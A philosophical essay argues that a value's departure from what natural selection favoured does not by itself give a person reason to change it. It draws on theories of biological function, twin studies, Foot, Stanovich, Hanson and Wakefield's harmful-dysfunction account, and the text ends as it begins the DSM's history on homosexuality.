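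In Sotala's worked example, a breeder starts with 100 moths of various colours and lets the ones that look pale enough reproduce. On average, each copy of the gene variant for paleness leaves 45 copies in the next generation, and each copy of the variant for darkness leaves 32.5, and these numbers are the variants' fitnesses. But the breeder was trying to get pale moths, and it would be odd to say she was trying to get fit ones. Whatever colour she had preferred, the variant for it would have had the higher fitness. *Concepts of fitness and selection* defends a similar view of fitness in general. On each of the four definitions it examines, fitness can be understood as a measure of how intense selection is, which is why one can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

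The commenter who had defended the contraception example objected that the breeder differs from the birds. The breeder chooses a colour first, and the pale moths reproduce more because of her choice. In the wild, the state of the trees determines which moths survive, and the population's colour changes as a result. Survival and reproduction explain why selection changed direction each time, so they seem closer than any particular colour to what selection is for.

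This is a good reason to think that fitness picks out a real pattern in evolution, but a process can follow a pattern without having a goal. Water runs downhill, but water that collects in a pond halfway down has not failed at anything. TekhneMakre came to a similar view by the end of the dialogue with Cannell, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, and withdrew the claim that people's goals conflict with evolution's because "evolution isn't an agent". TekhneMakre still held that selection had favoured one thing and produced creatures that pursue another.

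That remaining claim is true, but it is not a charge against a person's values, because it gives no reason why they ought to score highly for fitness. A critic looking for a biological fault could instead ask whether one of the adaptations that selection produced has failed in a particular person. This individual form of the charge depends on whether genes contain a design for values.

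## Whether genes contain a template for values

Doctors can recognise a faulty heart valve because they know what hearts are for and what a healthy one looks like. Values could be faulty in the same way only if human genes contain a common template for them. Even then, we could use the template to identify faults only if biologists could tell what it is.

### Four candidates for the template

The most literal candidate for a template is the human reference genome, a standard DNA sequence against which laboratories compare other people's. Researchers assembled it from the DNA of a few volunteers, and most of it came from one man. Where people differ, it usually contains whatever variant the volunteer carried, and some of those variants raise the risk of disease. Geneticists use it as a fixed point for comparison, much as surveyors use sea level, so a difference from it is not in itself a defect.

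The statistically normal human has the most common or average version of every trait, including any faults that are common enough. If most seventy-year-olds have bad teeth, so does the statistically normal seventy-year-old. The species-typical design is the set of adaptations that nearly all members of a species of a given sex and age have. It doesn't include bad teeth, because they are not an adaptation. The last candidate is the design that worked in ancestral environments, which consists of whatever helped our ancestors reproduce where they lived. People today may no longer have all of it.

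The candidates lead to different conclusions about digesting milk. Babies make lactase, an enzyme that breaks down the sugar in milk. Most people make much less of it as adults, but in populations with a long history of dairy farming, most adults keep making it. A Danish woman might drink a glass of milk every morning, while the same glass would give a Thai woman stomach cramps.

At the DNA position that matters most among Europeans, the reference genome has the variant for making less lactase, so the Danish woman differs from it. She is also abnormal among the world's adults, about two-thirds of whom digest milk sugar poorly, though in Copenhagen the Thai woman is abnormal. Neither departs from the species-typical design, because neither version is common enough among adults to be part of it.

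The ancestral design depends on which ancestors we choose. Fifty thousand years ago, before anyone kept cows, adults had no use for lactase, and by that standard the Danish woman is unusual. But the enzyme was useful to the herders of the last few thousand years, and a descendant who stopped making it would fall short of their design. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, give the gene for digesting milk as an example of an adaptation to local conditions.

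Anyone who wants a template for values therefore has to choose a candidate and defend the choice. Nobody defends the reference genome as a norm, and under a purely statistical norm every unusual taste would be a fault. The other two candidates are more promising because they concern parts that do something useful, but they require an account of what a part is for.

### What a heart is for

A theory of function has to explain why hearts are for pumping blood and not for making a thumping noise, although they do both. According to the encyclopedia entry *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), Larry Wright's answer is that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X's being there. Pumping is the heart's function because we have hearts because they pump blood, and the noise plays no part in why we have them. Wright wanted the formula to cover artefacts as well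 as organs, and critics found counterexamples to such a general formula.

Natural selection gives the "because" a more definite meaning. On the selected-effects theory, which Neander (1991) defends in *Functions as Selected Effects*, the proper function of a trait is the effect for which natural selection selected it. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, offers a broader definition that also covers words and tools. Roughly, a thing has the function of doing F if one of these conditions holds:

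- It is a copy of earlier things that did F, and it exists because they did.
- It comes from a device whose own function is to do F, and which normally does F by producing things of this kind.

A diseased heart meets the first condition even if it cannot pump. Genes for building it exist because earlier hearts pumped. Pumping is therefore its function, and it malfunctions when it fails to pump. Millikan regards this as the main advantage of basing function on history, since theories based only on what a thing can do now have trouble explaining how it can be defective. A thing can even have a function that it usually fails to perform. For example, mating displays are for attracting mates, even if most of them fail to attract one.

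Robert Cummins's account of functions, which *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* quotes, leaves out history. A part has the function of doing F, relative to an explanation of what some larger system can do, if and only if the part can do F and the explanation succeeds partly by citing that ability. For example, the circulation can carry oxygen round the body partly because the heart can pump. A part that can't do F lacks that function, so if a heart has a hole in it and can't keep enough blood moving, Cummins accepts that it does not malfunction. A part can even have a function in bringing about a disease, if the disease is what we want to explain.

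Boorse (1977), in *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, relies on statistics instead. He starts with a reference class, a group of organisms with the same functional design, such as human males of a certain age. A part's normal function is what it typically contributes, within that class, to an individual's survival and reproduction. A person is healthy if every part is ready to perform its normal functions with at least typical efficiency, and a disease is an internal state that reduces some functional ability below that level. So a thirty-year-old man's heart is diseased if it pumps less well than is typical of men his age, regardless of the history of hearts. Boorse uses "disease" broadly enough to include warts and colour blindness, which do not make anyone ill, and he insists that his account is free of value judgements.

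His version of species-typical design is a composite, like the frog in a textbook, which perhaps no actual frog matches in every detail. Where a species has several versions of a trait, the design includes them as alternatives. Human blood is typically A, B, AB or O, so nobody has the wrong blood group. The same reasoning would apply to the two women and their milk.

### Swampman and the heart that never worked

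In *Malfunctions*, Davies (2000) denies that selection history can explain malfunction. Selection favoured hearts that pumped over variants that didn't, so the kind that succeeded was hearts that can pump. If we define the kind by that success, a heart that cannot pump does not belong to it and has no function that it could fail to perform. If we widen the kind to include every variant of the organ, we have to assign the function even to variants that selection eliminated.

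*Teleological Notions in Biology* describes a reply from Ema Sullivan-Bissett, who makes membership of the kind depend partly on structure. On her account, something with the right descent can be a heart if it is built enough like other hearts, whether or not it pumps. Davies's argument also seems weaker when a heart has worked for fifty years before an infection damages it, since that heart once belonged to the successful kind. His argument has most force against defects present from the start, such as the receptor fault that Wentworth suspects in himself. The structural reply is persuasive for hearts, which anatomists can recognise by their chambers and position. It is harder to apply to whatever produces a particular feeling, because scientists know much less about its structure.

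A case that the philosopher Donald Davidson invented in 1987 raises a different problem about history. Lightning destroys Davidson as he stands near a dead tree in a swamp, and by coincidence it turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, called Swampman, goes home and greets Davidson's friends. Davidson thought Swampman could not mean anything by its words, because it had no past in which to learn them.

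Millikan discusses a similar accidental double. The thing in its chest pumps like a heart but is not a copy of anything, so on her theory it has no function, and nothing in the double can be defective. On Cummins's account, the thing would have the same function as any other heart. On Boorse's, the answer depends on whether the double is human, which is doubtful if belonging to a species requires having parents of that species.

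The Swampman case does not trouble Millikan, because she is proposing a theory of what functions are in the actual world, where nothing so complex has ever arisen without a history. Chemists made the same kind of claim when they identified water with H₂O. This is a fair defence of the theory, but the case is still awkward for anyone who wants to use functions to decide what is wrong with a person's values. Swampman would seem to have all Davidson's loves and aversions, but on her theory none of them could be broken. If an illness took away his affection for his friends, he might want it back as badly as anyone would, even though no function had failed.

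### From hearts to desires

A man of thirty who has never felt sexual desire has no desire that could malfunction, so on the selected-effects theory any fault must lie in the mechanism that produces sexual desire in other people. That mechanism presumably exists because it led our ancestors to have children. If his does not work, it is malfunctioning in the same sense as a diseased heart. Jerome Wakefield's account of mental disorder, which "How psychiatry decides that a desire is a disorder" discusses, builds on this idea. By contrast, nothing has malfunctioned in a couple who use contraception, because only their circumstances prevent the usual result, much as healthy lungs fail under water.

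On Cummins's account, a biologist could report only that the man lacks an ability others have. On Boorse's, he has a disease if his capacity for desire contributes less to reproduction than is typical for men his age, even if he is content. But Boorse counts contributions to both survival and reproduction, and these can conflict. A woman without sexual desire may have fewer children but also a lower risk of dying in childbirth. Autzen (2019), in *Survival, reproduction and health*, finds the same problem in bodily disease. If we combine survival and reproduction by measuring fitness, hereditary breast and ovarian cancer syndrome does not count as a disorder, presumably because the cancers often develop after a woman has had her children.

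The choice of reference class matters too. The man falls below typical efficiency for men of thirty, but he is typical of men of thirty who feel no sexual desire. Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, argues that Boorse cannot defend his claim to have kept value judgements out, and the choice of class could easily involve one. Werkhoven (2020), in *Health and Reference Classes*, concludes that Kingma's arguments do not refute the theory. Boorse's best answer is probably that a group needs its own working design to count as a separate class, as male and female bodies have, and that men without sexual desire do not have one.

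Most desires, such as wanting to see Venice, are too specific to have been selected for in our ancestors. Millikan's second condition can cover these cases, because a new desire can take its function from the device that produced it. She also argues that conscious purposes and intentions have functions that match their contents. If so, an intention to remain childless has the function of keeping someone childless, and it fails only if that person has a child. A critic who accepts her theory can't call an intention defective because of its content, and has to show that something went wrong in the mechanism behind it.

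### What people's minds have in common

Tooby and Cosmides argue that such mechanisms must be nearly the same in everyone. A complex adaptation needs many genes working together, but sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes, because each child gets a random half of each parent's. If the necessary genes varied much from person to person, hardly anyone would receive the full set. Suppose a mechanism needs fifty genes, and 90% of people have each one, independently of the others. Then only 0.9⁵⁰ of people, or about one in 200, have all fifty. Even if 99% of people have each gene, only about 60% have them all. A complex mechanism can therefore persist only if nearly everyone has nearly all the genes for it.

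Even men and women, whose bodies differ in many coordinated ways, have nearly all the same genes. A switch on the Y chromosome determines which developmental programme runs. In alligators, the temperature of the egg determines this. Tooby and Cosmides conclude that any personality types with complex designs of their own must also depend on genes that everyone has. They expect circumstances to determine a person's type more often than a gene does, because a type that a gene fixes at conception may not suit the world the person grows up in.

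They also have to explain why people still differ so much genetically. They think much of this variation protects people against parasites without changing the design. They compare bodies to three houses with the same layout, built of wood, brick and stone. Termites from the wooden house can't eat the stone one, and in the same way, a germ adapted to one person's proteins may do badly in a neighbour. As a side effect, the variation alters how strongly psychological mechanisms respond. Everyone may have the same mechanism for aggression, for example, while some people have a "shorter fuse". In that case the mechanism is an adaptation, but the differences in how easily it is triggered probably aren't.

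If this argument is right, genes contain a template for the mechanisms that produce feelings and desires, but that template leaves much about a person's values open. Tooby and Cosmides suppose that everyone has a mechanism for sexual jealousy. Someone who has never had reason to suspect a partner may never have felt jealous, even though the mechanism works properly. Differences in the strength of jealousy are also weak evidence of a fault, because if selection did not favor a particular strength, there is no correct strength to depart from. Some people may still have real defects. Tooby and Cosmides compare human genetic variation to 10,000 microscopic lesions scattered through every brain, along with a few larger ones, which stand for mutations that disrupt the design. To show that a particular person's values are broken, a critic would have to find damage of that larger kind, and an unusual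 value is not enough to establish it.

The philosopher of biology David Hull argued in 1986 that there is no fixed human nature. He held that a species is a lineage, so people are human because of their descent rather than because they share a set of traits. A trait that is universal now may once have been rare and may become rare again, and Hull was reluctant to base anything as important as human rights on such traits. Tooby and Cosmides can accept most of this, and so can Boorse, who holds only that designs are very stable except over evolutionary time. A surgeon can rely on today's patient having a pancreas near the stomach whether or not people will still have one in a million years. Hull's argument does count against treating the shared design as a specification that people are supposed to meet, since every adaptation we now share began as a departure from the design of the time.

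Selection can also keep several types in one population. Suppose two animals compete for food worth 2 offspring, and losing a fight costs 8. Hawks fight until one of them wins, while doves give way to hawks and share with each other. Two hawks average (2 − 8)/2 = −3 each. A hawk gets 2 when it meets a dove, which gets nothing, and two doves get 1 each. If a proportion p of the animals are hawks, the average payoffs are

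hawk: −3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 5p

dove: 0 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 − p

Hawks and doves do equally well when p, the proportion of hawks, is 1/4. Hawks do better than doves when they are rarer than that and worse when they are more common, so the population settles at one hawk for every three doves. Selection maintains both types, but taking the majority as the template would class the hawks as defective.

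Tooby and Cosmides allow for mixtures like this if a single gene or an environmental cue selects the type, or if genes only turn a response up or down. They doubt that such mixtures explain much of the heritable variation in human psychology. The example is also a difficulty for the selected-effects theory. Christie and colleagues, whose argument appears in *Teleological Notions in Biology*, point out that a trait can help when rare and harm when common, so it is hard to explain the trait by one beneficial effect. Samir Okasha replied that the problem may be less severe if populations usually settle into a stable balance, as the hawks and doves do.

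### How much a genome can specify

The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, so it holds roughly 750 megabytes of information. A brain has about 100 trillion connections, far too many for the genome to list. But a short set of instructions can produce a complicated result, and development also relies on stable features of the environment. Tooby and Cosmides give the example of ants, in which diet determines whether a female becomes a worker or a queen, though no diet can turn her into another species.

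A more serious difficulty is that many values concern things a person has to learn about. Suppose selection would have favoured a dread of death itself. Children are not born with the idea of death, and once they acquire it, the neurons that represent it probably differ from one child to another. Genes can't wire those neurons to fear in advance, because nothing determines beforehand which neurons they will be. Genes can much more easily attach pleasure or distress to signals that are there from the start, such as sweetness and pain, and learning can then extend these feelings to other things. No gene makes a woman love a particular stretch of river, but she may come to love it because she inherited a liking for open water and spent her summers there with her grandfather.

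However, learning depends on what is already in the mind. Tooby and Cosmides consider the claim that girls learn how to behave by watching their parents. If that is true, something must already make a girl more likely to copy her mother than her father. A creature also has to find some things rewarding before it can learn from experience to want others. Dung flies are attracted to the smell of excrement, so they would learn different things from a field of cows than we would.

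If genes supply mechanisms that turn different experiences into different values, we might define the template as the values those mechanisms would produce under normal conditions, but normal conditions are hard to define. Millikan gives the example of a mouse called Amos, who tends to run away from cats, though not under water or at 1,000 degrees Fahrenheit. We can't define normal conditions as the average conditions for mice. If someone threw all the other mice into outer space, Amos's main disposition under normal conditions would, by that definition, be to explode. We also can't use the conditions that would be best for Amos, because those include a world without cats. Millikan concludes that we have to look at the conditions in which such dispositions helped mice survive in the past.

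For human values, this would mean choosing among childhoods in foraging bands, farming villages and many other places, which presumably led people to care about different things. Someone who grew up in a modern city might share few of those people's values, even if every mechanism in her brain worked properly.

### What twin studies measure

Behaviour geneticists have found that genes help to explain why people's values differ. They often study twins, because identical twins have virtually the same DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, any extra likeness between identical twins comes from their genes. The simplest estimate of heritability is

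h² = 2(r₁ − r₂)

where r₁ is the correlation between identical twins and r₂ the correlation between fraternal twins. If the correlations for religiosity were 0.5 and 0.3, its heritability would be 0.4, meaning that genetic differences accounted for 40% of the variation between people.

In 2015 Tinca Polderman and colleagues combined results for 17,804 traits from studies of more than 14 million pairs of twins. The average heritability was 0.49, and growing up in the same family had little effect on most traits. Political, religious and moral attitudes are moderately heritable, and the main personality traits have a heritability of about 0.4.

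These findings are strong evidence against the view that upbringing alone gives people their values. But they don't show that genes contain a template for values, because heritability measures the differences between people, not what they have in common. As Tooby and Cosmides point out, nearly everyone is born with two legs, so the number of legs has a heritability of about zero, even though genes build legs. Selection tends to remove heritable variation in the traits that matter most for reproduction. If genes gave every parent the same capacity to love their children, a twin study would find no heritable differences in that capacity.

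Heritability also depends on people's circumstances. If a government gave every child the same schooling and religious instruction, upbringing would explain less of the variation in belief, so the heritability of belief would rise even though nobody's genes had changed.

Heritability also cannot identify which version of a trait is correct. Height is highly heritable, but this does not imply that there is a correct height. Suppose religiosity has a heritability of 0.4. Believers might have the mechanisms that selection favoured while sceptics have damaged ones, or the reverse, or both groups might have the same mechanisms with slightly different settings. Twin correlations could be the same in all three cases.

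## Why a biological fault need not be a reason to change

Suppose biologists could show, as twin studies cannot, that one of a person's values results from a malfunction. For example, a retired accountant has a small stroke, and within weeks she loves painting, which used to bore her. She paints every morning and is happier than she has been in years. Part of her brain no longer does the job that natural selection shaped it to do, and without the damage she would not love painting. If premise 4 is right, the malfunction does not by itself give her a reason to want to stop loving it.

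A man has a similar stroke and develops a passion for gambling. He is losing his family's savings, so he has a strong reason to seek treatment. Both patients have a malfunction, so the malfunction cannot explain why only he has a reason to change. If he had picked up gambling from his workmates, without any malfunction, he would be losing the savings just as fast and would have as much reason to stop.

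A fault can still be evidence of harm. The accountant should see a neurologist, because a second stroke might kill her. Selection also favoured many mechanisms that keep people alive and in company, so people are often worse off when one of them fails. According to a Metapsychology review of Keith Stanovich's book *The Robot's Rebellion*, the brain's automatic systems usually serve our interests by serving those of our genes. A doctor who finds a fault is therefore right to look for harm, but if there is none, the doctor can't cite the fault itself as the harm.

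### Rules that apply to people who don't care about them

A defender of the charge may answer that the accountant's contentment is irrelevant, because a standard still applies to people who are indifferent to it. In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives*, the philosopher Philippa Foot (1972) explains why this is true and why it doesn't help the defender. If you tell a traveller that he should take a certain train, and then learn that he isn't going where you thought, you take the advice back. But a club secretary who tells a member that he should not bring ladies into the smoking room doesn't take this back on learning that the member is resigning tomorrow. Similarly, under the rules of etiquette, someone who receives a third-person invitation should reply in the third person, even if he thinks the rule is nonsense.

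The rule is enough to support the secretary's "should", but the member may still have no reason to obey. Foot says that considerations of etiquette have no "automatic reason-giving force", and that a man might be right to deny that he had any reason to do "what's done". A standard can therefore apply to people regardless of what they want and still lack authority, because it only classifies their behaviour as correct or incorrect.

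A diagnosis of malfunction is like the secretary's remark about the smoking-room rule. The neurologist is right not to withdraw the diagnosis when the accountant says how much she enjoys painting. But this doesn't show that the diagnosis gives her a reason to change, because the smoking-room rule is just as firm, even for someone who has no reason to follow it.

People can't resign from the human species as they can from a club, but that alone doesn't give them a reason to meet its biological standards. A short man can't resign from being shorter than average either, and that gives him no reason to wish he were taller. Foot makes a similar point about morality, which people often call inescapable. She replies that etiquette is inescapable too, in the sense that rude behaviour is still rude when the person doesn't care. She suspects that any further feeling of being bound comes from the strictness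 of moral teaching, and compares it to feeling as if you are falling when you are not moving.

Foot argued that moral judgements have no better claim than etiquette to give everyone reasons, and that a man who rejects morality "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". Many philosophers disagree, and according to Women in Parenthesis (2021) Foot herself later rejected the comparison with etiquette (see "Human flourishing and moral truth as standards"). Premise 4 does not depend on her conclusion, because someone who thinks that morality binds everybody can still class biological function with etiquette. A critic who wants to class biological function with morality has to say what the two have in common besides applying to people who don't care about them.

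Even if biology has no authority, there is plenty to say to a father who feels nothing for his children. They need food and attention whether or not his brain works as it evolved to. Some people may fear that there would be nothing to say to him, and Foot discusses the same fear about morality, that people might stop caring about justice. She points to the siege of Leningrad, where the city's survival depended on its citizens' loyalty, yet they do not seem to have panicked at the thought that loyalty can lapse.

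### What an owner has and genes lack

The owner of a dishwasher has a plan for it, an interest in clean plates, and an agreement with the shop that sold it to him. Genes have no plans, interests or agreements, but some uses of the analogy don't require all three.

Something can be faulty by the standard of a plan or of the history of copying that produced it. Nobody planned the heart, but a biologist can still call one faulty because of that history. A fault gives somebody a reason to make a repair only if they have an interest in the thing working. A tenant who finds an old dishwasher in his new flat never bought it or planned to have one, but he has a reason to get it working if he wants clean plates.

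Showing that something is faulty does not show that it has a reason to do its job. An ordinary dishwasher has no reasons at all, so an employee is a better comparison. A kitchen porter who has agreed to wash dishes and accepts wages for it has a reason to wash them, even when he would rather not. That reason comes from his agreement, and people have made no such agreement with their genes.

In *The Robot's Rebellion*, Stanovich (2004) writes that evolution constructed us "to serve the interests of our genes", and that people who think genes exist to copy *us* have it backwards. Dawkins said we must be able to translate this kind of language into literal terms. In those terms, a couple's decision not to have a third child makes some gene variants very slightly rarer, but it doesn't leave the genes worse off.

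Descendants share fewer of a person's genes with each generation, which weakens the objection that the spread of those genes is a kind of survival because they are part of the person. Stanovich notes that a child gets half of a parent's genes, and that by the fifth generation the overlap is down to one thirty-second. He quotes Dawkins's remark that Elizabeth II descended directly from William the Conqueror but quite probably carried none of his genes.

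We also don't owe our genes anything for having made us. People may owe something to the parents who brought them up, because the parents went to trouble for their sake. But if a snowstorm strands two strangers at the same station and they later marry, their daughter owes the snowstorm nothing, even though she would not exist without it.

### If someone had designed us

Suppose instead that a conscious creator designed human beings and wanted them to have as many descendants as possible. There would then be a plan, and someone with an interest in it. People who don't want children would be faulty by the standard of the creator's design, much as a dishwasher can be faulty by the standard of its manufacturer's.

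Stanovich compares people to NASA's Mars explorer, a machine that does have conscious makers. As Susan Blackmore explains in her review of *The Robot's Rebellion*, signals take so long to reach Mars that the engineers could not steer the robot from Earth, so they had to give it general goals and a flexible intelligence. Such a robot might become conscious and find that it would rather watch dust storms than drill into rocks. Like the dishwasher that would rather wash dishes than go to the scrapyard, it might have a reason to drill if the engineers threatened to switch it off, and perhaps some reason to spare them disappointment. But these reasons would apply equally to a robot that somebody else had built to watch dust storms, so NASA's original purpose seems to add nothing to them.

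Human parents sometimes have a purpose in mind too. A farmer and his wife have a son so that someone will take over the farm, and the boy grows up knowing this. If he decides to become a nurse, he may owe them an honest explanation and some help at harvest. Few people would say he has to farm because his parents had him for that purpose.

Religious believers may hold that the creator who made us is also perfectly good, or knows better than we do how we should live. Such a creator's purpose for us would be excellent evidence about what we have reason to do, and perhaps would bind us directly. But its authority would depend on the creator's goodness or wisdom. If we learned that our creator had designed us to fight wars for its amusement, that would give us no reason to fight. Natural selection is neither good nor wise, so replacing the creator with natural selection removes what made the religious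 answer plausible.

### Rebelling against the genes

Stanovich thinks that people should pursue their own goals even when doing so conflicts with spreading their genes. He borrows Dawkins's picture of genes as replicators, which make copies of themselves, and organisms as the vehicles that carry them. A bacterium's genes may specify exactly what it does in given circumstances. Humans also have automatic responses, for example to hunger and sexual stimulation, but their slower analytic system can overrule these responses. Prospect's review of his book gives the example of contraception, which serves the vehicle's goals and frustrates the genes'. Stanovich's "robot's rebellion" is a programme of mental reform through which people would set more of their own goals.

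The obvious objection is that the rebel's own goals also come from genes and culture. Genes made sex pleasant for the couple who use contraception, and a wish to write novels comes from a culture that has novels. Stanovich treats the contents of culture as memes, a second kind of replicator that spreads when people copy one another. He concedes that no neutral position exists from which to judge them all, so the process of judging them is circular. Blackmore calls it a kind of bootstrapping.

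Stanovich's example is Huckleberry Finn, who wants to help his friend Jim escape from slavery but feels guilty because his upbringing has taught him that this is wrong. We want Huck to follow his gut sympathy, the kind of response that genes equip people with, and ignore the memes from his upbringing. Stanovich explains that Huck took in those memes without ever reflecting on them. The rebel therefore has to examine each goal rather than simply reject whatever came from genes.

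Premise 4 is compatible with the view that all of a person's goals come from genes or culture. The objection about origins threatens the premise only if a goal's origin determines whether it can give someone a reason. If it did, a man who wished to serve his genes would be no better off than the rebel, since his wish must also have come from genes or culture.

Blackmore's objection is harder to answer. She agrees with Stanovich that there is no inner self separate from genes and memes, but asks why anyone should side with the vehicle. A person might put the planet's ecosystem first, or think great science and literature more important than any individual. She is right that nothing in the biology favours the vehicle. What we ought to do doesn't follow from biological facts alone, so genes have no authority over us, and Stanovich can't derive a duty to put ourselves first. But her objection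 doesn't support the claim that our values are broken. A woman who cares more about coral reefs than about her own comfort has a reason to protect reefs, and it doesn't come from her genes' success or from her being a vehicle.

Some evolutionary psychologists would judge people by older goals. In *Adaptationism*, Cosmides and Tooby (2021) argue that nothing justifies measuring human rationality by methods developed for modern goals, such as producing scientific knowledge or understanding markets, because these are the wrong goals from an evolutionary perspective. That is fair if we want to know whether a mental mechanism does what it evolved to do. But a woman choosing a pension wants enough money to live on at eighty, and a habit of thought that served foragers well may leave her poor. She can ask what justifies measuring her choice by the foragers' goals. Appealing to an evolutionary perspective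 would assume that it has an authority which, under premise 4, it does not have.

### Deriving prescriptions from evolved value

A few philosophers have tried to show that evolution does supply reasons. George Felis (2009), in *Evolved Value and the Foundations of Ethical Theory*, knows the usual trap. Monkeys and dogs react badly to unfair treatment, as people do, but this can't show that fairness is good, since researchers chose to study fairness because they already valued it. He takes a different route. In his reading, Aristotle, Kant and Mill each begin with something that is, as a matter of fact, valuable in itself to every human being, and derive their prescriptions from that. For Mill it is happiness. Felis begins with fitness, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

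1. What is valuable in itself to an organism is, in effect, whatever benefits its fitness.
2. Selection for helping relatives and returning favours extends what is valuable to an organism so that it includes certain others.
3. In human beings, cultural selection extends it further, so that in at least one respect it includes everybody.
4. This shared value is a foundation for claims about how people ought to act.

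If the argument works, fitness is a source of reasons, so premise 4 of the case against the charge is false. Most of the difficulty is in Felis's first step. Mill's starting point is attractive because people care about being happy, but hardly anyone cares about their fitness in that way, as Soares's thought experiment illustrates. Felis could define "valuable to an organism" as "good for its fitness", but the accountant can ask why she should pursue what is valuable in that sense. If he means that fitness gives her a reason to act, he needs an argument that still works when fitness conflicts with everything else she cares about.

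In *Is Biology a Normative Science?*, the philosopher Colin McGinn imagines conflicts of this kind. In one, a trait acts like a strange disease and sends all of an animal's energy to its reproductive organs. Animals with the trait are sickly and unhappy and die young, but they have more offspring than their healthy rivals. In another, some animals permanently lose consciousness at a certain age, and their bodies then reproduce even more successfully. If an adaptation is just a trait that increases the number of offspring, both traits are adaptations.

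McGinn still thinks there is room for a second, normative biology, closer to medicine, in which an adaptation is a trait that contributes to something good, such as health or knowledge. He argues that because pain evolved and is bad, a biologist who studies it is already studying something with negative value. But he denies that "good" means "what natural selection selects". In his view, evolution produced valuable things but isn't what makes them valuable.

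In McGinn's normative biology, a fault does bear on what someone should do, because it makes a life worse. A critic using this sense of "fault" must therefore show that the accountant's life has got worse since her stroke. It is not enough to show that her brain departs from what selection favoured, because in McGinn's first example the animals without the trait leave fewer offspring but have better lives.

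### Hanson's prediction

In *On Evolved Values*, Robin Hanson considers which values will survive, leaving aside whether they are good. He describes present human values as a mess of habits and desires that we barely understand. Selection favours creatures that behave as if they wanted many descendants, and he expects that with enough evolution our descendants will know, directly and abstractly, that they value having many descendants. A single abstract aim would help them work out what to do in varied surroundings. He thinks this will happen under almost any political system. For example, if a government decided who could reproduce, selection would favour people who were good at influencing the government.

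Small differences in growth can have large effects. In *Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift* (2026), Hanson points out that the Amish have doubled in number every twenty years for over a century. If a group of one million did the same alongside a billion other people whose numbers stayed constant, it would reach 1.024 billion after 200 years, growing from about one person in a thousand to just over half of everyone. This assumes that the doubling continues for two centuries and that the children keep their parents' values.

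People may also be able to prevent it. Hanson says that a strong world government could slow evolution to a crawl, though he thinks the drawbacks would be too great. A commenter on his essay *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* argued that creatures who love fun can preserve what they value by deliberately making other creatures who love it, much as engineers preserve a good engine by controlling changes to its design.

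Even if Hanson is right that a value will disappear, his prediction is not a criticism of it, just as a language dying out doesn't mean its speakers speak it badly. Hanson grants that you might not care much about winning "this evolutionary game". He says only that you must then accept that people like you will account for a shrinking share of what happens in the future.

The prediction becomes a reason if we add the premise that you want your values to go on shaping people's lives long after your death. Hanson often includes this premise. In *Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift* he lists democracy, pacifism and gender equality among the features of today's culture that may vanish, and says what you will need to do "if you want such features to last". His advice is then like Foot's advice to the traveller, which you would withdraw if the traveller didn't want to reach that destination.

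Many people do want their values to outlast them. Someone who has campaigned all her life against beating children presumably hopes that nobody will start again after she dies. But a man who loves playing chess with his brother on Sundays need not mind whether anyone plays chess in the year 2500. Hanson's argument therefore gives the campaigner a reason to act, but not the chess player, at least as far as his chess is concerned.

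In *Overcoming Sincere Prestige Bias*, Hanson says that adaptation need not be our only value, but that no value lasts long unless it belongs to a package that is good at surviving. He compares our situation to having one hour to pack a suitcase before an invasion. What you pack matters, but packing and leaving soon matters more. This is advice about preserving what you care about, and the campaigner could follow it by raising children who share her views or by persuading large families to adopt them.

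Some writers go further and want people to value adaptation itself. In *Skinner, Stewart, Wilson on Deliberate Culture* (2026), Hanson reports that John Stewart's *Evolution's Arrow* (2000) calls for us to change our psychology so that we do. That might sometimes be the most effective way to adapt, since people often pursue a thing more reliably if they want it for its own sake. But the change could defeat its purpose. A man who wants his great-grandchildren to speak Welsh has a reason to have children and to speak Welsh to them. If he came to care only about how many descendants he had, he would raise his children in whichever language helped them have more children.

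## How psychiatry decides that a desire is a disorder

Psychiatrists have to decide which unusual desires count as disorders, because some patients, like the gambler, plainly need help and others, like the painter, may not. In 1992 Jerome Wakefield, who teaches social work and psychiatry, proposed that a disorder is a "harmful dysfunction", and philosophers of psychiatry have argued about this proposal ever since.

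### Wakefield's two conditions

As Wakefield and Conrad (2019), in *Does the harm component of the harmful dysfunction analysis need rethinking?*, explain the account, a condition is a disorder only if both of these are true:

- Some feature of the person fails to perform a function that natural selection gave it.
- This failure harms the person, as judged by social values.

The dysfunction condition applies the selected-effects theory to the mind. It excludes suffering that a healthy mind produces. A widow who can hardly eat for a fortnight after her husband's death suffers terribly, but presumably nothing in her has malfunctioned. The condition also excludes behaviour that merely offends other people. In the nineteenth century, some doctors recognised a disease called drapetomania, which supposedly made slaves run away. Slave owners thought running away was bad, but no evolved mechanism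 has failed in someone who wants to escape from slavery.

Under the harm condition, a failure that does the person no harm is not a disorder. Wakefield's examples include fused toes, and dyslexia in a society without writing. Another is a small red dot on his own abdomen, where a capillary grew in the wrong direction and joined the skin. He counts it as a dysfunction but not a disorder, because it doesn't affect him and his clothes almost always cover it.

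Wakefield (2014), in *The Biostatistical Theory Versus the Harmful Dysfunction Analysis, Part 1*, therefore holds that dysfunction is necessary for disorder but not sufficient. This is an important concession from someone who bases disorder on evolution. In his view, the accountant's stroke is a disorder, but her new love of painting is not, because it does her no harm. The gambler's passion is a disorder, but the same passion picked up from workmates would not be, because it would involve no dysfunction. So people can have reason to change a desire that no psychiatrist should diagnose.

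Christopher Boorse, whose statistical theory of disease has no harm condition, thinks Wakefield has misdescribed medicine. In *Wakefield's Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory* (2024), he points out that dermatologists classify red dots like Wakefield's as harmless skin diseases. Pathologists also find traces of emphysema, a lung disease, in perhaps half the population, and most of these people never have a symptom. This is good evidence about how doctors use the word "disease". But Boorse agrees that we need further criteria to decide which diseases are harmful, which insurers should cover and which excuse a crime. He and Wakefield disagree about what to call a harmless dysfunction, but neither thinks that finding one settles what to do about it.

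### The 1973 decision on homosexuality

The American Psychiatric Association publishes the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, or DSM, which lists the conditions that American psychiatrists diagnose. The first edition, in 1952, classified homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance", and the second, in 1968, moved it to a category called "sexual deviations".

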